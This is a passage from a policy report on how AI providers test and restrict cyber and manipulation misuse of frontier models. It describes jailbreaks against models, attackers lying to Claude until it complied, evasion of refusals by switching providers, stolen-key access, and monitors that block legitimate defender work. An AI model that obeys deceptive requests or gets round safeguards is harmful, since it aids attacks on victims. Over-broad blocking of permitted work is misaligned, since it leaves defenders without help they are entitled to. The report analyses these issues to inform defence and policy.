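OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for dropping that threshold, but a weaker one for having no threshold at all, because the framework would not commit the company to any particular response if a future model were far more persuasive. OpenAI could have tracked the risk with modest effort by using a lower category that required regular trials but no automatic restrictions.

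Later in 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The level applies to models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe additional harm. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* covers the change but mistakenly credits the framework to OpenAI.

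Anthropic reports its own tests by tiers of harmful manipulation, but its September 2026 result was inconclusive. Both companies still need a way to measure persuasion, since nobody can verify it by checking whether a program ran.

All three approaches are also poorly suited to the influence operations that seem to do the most harm. A state that uses a model to harass one dissident or impersonate a friend doesn't need exceptional persuasiveness or a mass audience. Such a case would fall below any threshold for severe, large-scale harm.

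### Testing one model when attackers use several

In describing the threats it considered for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that a user could combine permitted steps across accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow. Its tests cover some orchestration because Astra could use subagents, but every subagent was also Astra. None of the cyber tests in Astra's card pairs it with another company's model.

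If a test is meant to estimate what a combination of models could do, testing the strongest model with its safeguards off gives a fair idea, because using a weaker model for part of an attack would usually make the attack less effective. A combination could still do better if the weaker model had a specialized skill, but most hacking tasks don't need one.

The problem is greater when providers test safeguards. Suppose an attack has ten stages. A strong model succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time but refuses to do two of them. A weaker open-weight model never refuses and succeeds at each stage half the time. If the stages are independent:

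- The strong model alone never completes the attack.
- The weak model alone completes it 0.1 per cent of the time.
- Together, with the weak model doing the two refused stages, they complete it about 11 per cent of the time.

The strong model would make success about a hundred times as likely, even though every request it accepted might look harmless. Each provider could still test its own model, find almost no completed attacks and conclude that it adds little risk.

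A better test would measure what an attacker can do with the best open-weight model, then measure again after adding the new model with its ordinary safeguards on. The difference would be the new model's uplift for someone who already has other models. Providers could run this test with automated agents, although the result would soon go out of date as open-weight models improved.

Testers also need to account for the scaffold, the code around a model. Guru and colleagues expect it to become the main difference between high-risk attackers and others, as it was for GTG-1002. Testers can try several scaffolds before release, but attackers will keep building better ones for as long as the model is available. A provider can withdraw a closed model to end its use in those scaffolds, but a developer can't recall open weights after release, so it has to allow for scaffolds and partner models that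 don't exist yet.

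## How providers restrict misuse, and how well it works

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can keep restricting it after release. No single safeguard is reliable, so providers combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published the most detail about its safeguards, and that detail mostly concerns cyberattacks.

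### The layers of safeguards

| Layer | Part of a workflow it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and identity checks | The person or organisation opening the account | What they do afterwards |
| Training to refuse | One conversation | Whether the user's explanation is true |
| Automated monitors | Each request and answer | The purpose of requests that look harmless |
| Review across an account | Patterns over many requests | Work done through other accounts or providers |
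| Bans | Everything the account would have done next | Harm already done |
| Sharing intelligence | Traces held by other companies, victims and governments | Whatever nobody has noticed |

Usage rules list what customers may not do and give the provider grounds to end their access. Identity checks also deter misuse somewhat, because a person who has shown a passport risks more by breaking the rules.

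Providers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model can consider the whole conversation, including the user's stated purpose, but it can't check whether the user is telling the truth. The operators of GTG-1002 lied to Claude about the purpose of their tasks. According to the account of the Mexican government breach, Claude first objected and then complied.

Automated monitors, or classifiers, are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests to a model and its answers in real time. Anthropic added monitors for cyberattacks to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026). When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, requests its monitors flagged went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users got a notice.

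A provider must keep records to review a whole account. Anthropic therefore requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including that of business customers, to be stored for 30 days, and says it will not use these records for training. Reviewers can look for patterns that appear only across several requests. Guru and colleagues describe work on detecting agents that carry out many steps on their own or decide where to go next in a network.

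A person whose account is banned may have others. The Bangladeshi operator who mass-produced invented news used 29 accounts. Sharing intelligence can help, because another company may recognise the same server or phrase. Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in industry and government, and it has promised to tell the US government quickly about significant ways to bypass its safeguards.

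### Why harmless-looking requests are the hard case

Few cybersecurity tasks are useful only to criminals. Anthropic sorts them into four categories for Fable 5's monitors:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, denial of service, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement | Block, until the company can better confirm who is asking |
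| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing patches | Allow |

In the second category, a criminal and a paid tester may send the same request. The difference is whether the target's owner has given permission, and the request does not contain that information.

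Many tasks in a malicious workflow, such as GTG-50029's search engine for stolen records, would fall into the benign category or outside the scheme. A monitor that checks requests one at a time could judge each one correctly and still miss the operation. Influence operations are even harder to detect, since any marketing department could ask for fifty enthusiastic posts. Reviewing activity across an account is the safeguard best suited to these cases, but it tends to work only after the operator has done enough to form a pattern.

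Anthropic deals with some of the uncertainty by blocking requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more attackers but also inconveniences more customers. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million sessions belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 99 of those and 1 per cent of the innocent sessions. It then flags about 10,000 innocent sessions, and only about one flagged session in a hundred belongs to an attacker. A provider that banned every flagged user would lose many customers, so it makes sense to block requests automatically but investigate before banning an account.

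### Access by verification

If the request does not show who is asking, the provider can find out separately. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the safeguards for people and organisations that prove they do security work. It now has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
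| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, as the company reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want Red Team Access need evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and must attest that they run background checks. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can watch for misuse, and they need separate approval to use the programme for their own clients.

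Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is more selective. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project began with about 50 participants. The 150 that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

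On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. All three tiers of the verification programme now include Mythos models. An independent researcher can apply for one with a passport and a plausible description of their work, though its safeguards would still block offensive work.

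OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI wrote that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the extra tiers OpenAI added in April for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with its ordinary and looser settings showed that a tier can have a large effect.

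That difference is large enough to make an approved account worth stealing. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the account to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply go back to ordinary access. OpenAI is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to SecurityBrief US.

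Verification can confirm a person's skills and employer but reveals little about their intentions, and stronger logins can't fix this. The students in GTG-10007, for example, were preparing for careers in security. Providers therefore still need to monitor approved users, which the storage requirement lets Anthropic do.

### Defenders who get blocked

Security professionals have complained that the monitors stop them from doing their jobs. AppSec Santa describes asking Claude Code about a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that targeted Claude Code. The monitor blocked the question. Anthropic's later list for Fable 5 classes news and general descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so by that standard the block was a mistake.

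In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reports a similar refusal that included a link to the verification programme. Approval for dual-use work came a few days after registration. That delay is tolerable for planned research, but someone dealing with a break-in may need an answer within the hour.

Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. In its statement on the American government's restrictions in June, it cited users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as evidence that they were strong. It tells users that a cautious margin let it release the model's other abilities widely and sooner, and that a reply from Opus 4.8 is better than no reply. It says it will narrow the margin as the monitors improve. It also warns that approved members of the programme may still find some permitted work blocked.

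The safeguards also affect work outside security. Anthropic said at launch that they diverted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions, a figure that includes its monitors for biology, chemistry and the copying of its models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, an independent test of general work tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable handled itself, 17.6 per cent on those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15 per cent of them. Both this estimate and Anthropic's figure could be right, because test tasks are harder and more technical than most people's requests. But users with demanding technical work probably encounter the safeguards more often than Anthropic's figure suggests.

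### Tests and error rates

Judging a monitor requires knowing how often it lets harmful requests through and how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic has not published either rate for ordinary use of Fable. It has published narrower results, mostly about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks can be universal, unlocking a wide range of harmful behaviour, or narrow, unlocking a single kind.

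| Test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward scheme, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Narrow ones may be enough for an attacker |
| Brief first test by the UK's AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Too short to show whether it would succeed |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner | The model complied with none, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Real workflows consist of many requests |
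| One reported jailbreak, after Anthropic retrained a monitor | Blocked in over 99% of cases | Covers only that technique |

These results are good evidence that a casual user can't get much help with an attack from Fable. They are weaker evidence about a patient, well-funded group, and the institute's progress in a short test is a reason to doubt that the safeguards would stop one. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice attackers before they use one at scale.

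Blocking 99 per cent of attempts also gives less protection than it seems to if nobody responds to the blocked ones. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitors therefore depend on account review, since a hundred blocked requests for exploits in one afternoon are easy to notice.

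Anthropic reported all four results itself. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside report with the number of attempts and successes would be more useful than this summary.

### The jailbreak that took Fable offline

Shortly after Fable's release, Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US Commerce Department responded on 12 June 2026 with export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026).

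Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still retrained a monitor to block the technique, which caused more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

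If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help, and the shutdown was out of proportion to this one finding. But officials in June could not know whether the researchers had found an isolated gap or the first of many, and they had no agreed scale for judging it.

Anthropic has worked with other companies to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but one that led a model to it today would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

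This is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first. But like Google DeepMind's threshold, it measures added harm, so if all models steadily do more for attackers, the change might never produce a serious score.

### What happened in real cases

None of the malicious cyber activity in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place on Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of these models in the report was a case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. The finding is encouraging, but the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August. Fable had been available for little more than two months by then, and a careful campaign could take longer to detect. The count is also hard to interpret because flagged requests from Fable users fell back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic does not say which model it would list for any misuse that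 followed.

Refusals did obstruct some operators using other models, including those behind the Bangui radio scripts and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Both seem to have carried on without the help they requested. The refusals were still worthwhile because they kept the models from contributing to the worst part of each operation.

Bans often came late. GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole data from several victims before Anthropic banned them, and some of the ShinyHunters break-ins took only hours. A review that takes a day is too slow to stop such a theft, though it can prevent later ones. Protection against fast intrusions has to come mostly from monitors that act on each request.

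Anthropic's published cases can't show how many attacks its safeguards prevented. Reports of notable operations seldom include people who gave up after a refusal, so most of the cases involve attackers who got past the early safeguards. The share of attackers who give up would be a better measure, but no provider has published a reliable estimate.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Most of the layers of protection depend on the person using an account being its owner. Programs normally connect to a model with an access key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. Companies sometimes leave these keys exposed in apps or public code. According to Anthropic, an attacker who steals a key can sell it or use it to run an attack at the owner's expense, with the activity appearing under the owner's name.

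The hacktivist behind GTG-50029 relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The identity check was useless in both cases because the provider had checked a legitimate customer. Stolen keys also make accounts harder to review, since the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's normal work. Shutting down the key interrupts an innocent business.

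A criminal market has developed for access to leading AI models. Brokers sell stolen keys and login sessions to fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access and replace each key as it runs out. Some sellers also defraud their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly used a different model, and its software stole the buyers' Anthropic logins for resale.

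Some thieves want models they cannot buy access to. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel booking systems, broke into a company that supplies the AI industry and stole its keys for several providers' models. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says that every attempt to reach one failed. Restricting a model evidently makes it a target, so the restriction also depends on the security of each partner approved to use the model.

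Providers can reduce the damage by making keys expire. The verification programme requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will no longer accept fixed keys. With a weekly limit, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had access for at most one week instead of three. However, these rules apply only to programme members, and criminals mostly collect keys from ordinary customers who may not know they have exposed them.

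### Other providers and open weights

Attackers refused by one provider can try another. One Chinese-speaking operator attempted autonomous attacks with DeepSeek, which failed. The operator had chosen DeepSeek because Western models refused to help with attacks, according to the OECD's machine-written summary. One case can't show that the refusals caused the failure, but safeguards that force attackers onto a weaker model are useful even when they don't prevent the attack.

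The more capable the best model that will not refuse, the less these restrictions achieve. Zhang points out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor its use, update its filters or withdraw it. Of the layers described above, a downloaded model keeps only its training to refuse, and users can undo that. In the tests of Kimi K3, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

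Restrictions on a closed model work only until an open-weight model matches its abilities. If open-weight models stay only months behind, as the AI Security Institute's estimate suggests, an attacker who can't get help from Fable today may be able to download a comparable model within a year.

Developers of open-weight models can still decide not to release a model. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting such releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear process for deciding when to do so. A developer that withheld a model would also lose users to competitors that released theirs.

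### Does restriction leave defenders behind?

The main argument for restricting access is that defenders who get a powerful model some months before attackers do can find and repair flaws that would otherwise lead to break-ins. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fix. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds weaknesses faster than organisations can repair them. If so, more scanning alone helps little, and Anthropic's fund of $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software may do more good if most of it is spent on patches.

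Limiting access to trusted defenders means that someone has to choose them. The first Glasswing participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which already had excellent security teams, while a small hospital had to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about countries. When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June, businesses and public bodies in allied states lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that a country has a serious weakness if it relies on another's AI for its cyber defence, and recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a fallback. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which helps defenders but also makes it impossible to stop criminals from using it.

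They also describe this as a future danger, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. An organisation that installs its updates and protects its passwords can prevent many of these intrusions without the newest model. This weakens the claim that restrictions leave most defenders helpless, at least for now. Withholding the strongest models also does little to stop attackers who exploit only basic failings.

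A compromise is to share what the model produces without giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a code-scanning product that works this way. Mythos searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't instruct it to write an exploit. Anthropic also plans to let security companies build Mythos into their own products in this way. An attacker could still use the product to find flaws in code they planned to attack, but the approach can reach many organisations that would never qualify for direct access.

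Strict limits on exploit writing and attacks on live systems are easy to justify, because few defenders need those abilities and those who do can apply for access. Blocking debugging or questions about a worm is much harder to justify, because it slows defenders' daily work and an attacker can get the same help from almost any other model.

### Legal duties

Laws now in force mostly require providers to assess and disclose risks, and seldom prescribe particular safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way to comply is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs the code.

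The code lists both kinds of misuse in malicious workflows, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, among the four risks that signatories must always examine. The other two are weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. For each risk, signatories must test the model, set in advance the level of risk they would accept, put safeguards in place and report to the EU's AI Office, including on serious incidents. The manipulation category concerns attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, so, like the providers' own thresholds, it would probably not cover the harassment of a single dissident.

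California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but doesn't mention manipulation. None of the published intrusions clearly meets it, because people directed most of them and the known damage was smaller.

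New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. It asked officials to design a voluntary scheme instead. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes its main provision, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence for exports of Fable and Mythos, which gave the government a power over releases that the order had said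 it would not create.

By December the voluntary approach had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They could supply the independent error rates that are missing today if they test the safeguards as well as the model and can publish their findings.

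Three bills in Congress would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. Approval would add another safeguard for models hosted by their developers, but it would be the last chance to prevent misuse of open-weight models. However, many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could publish them outside the United States.
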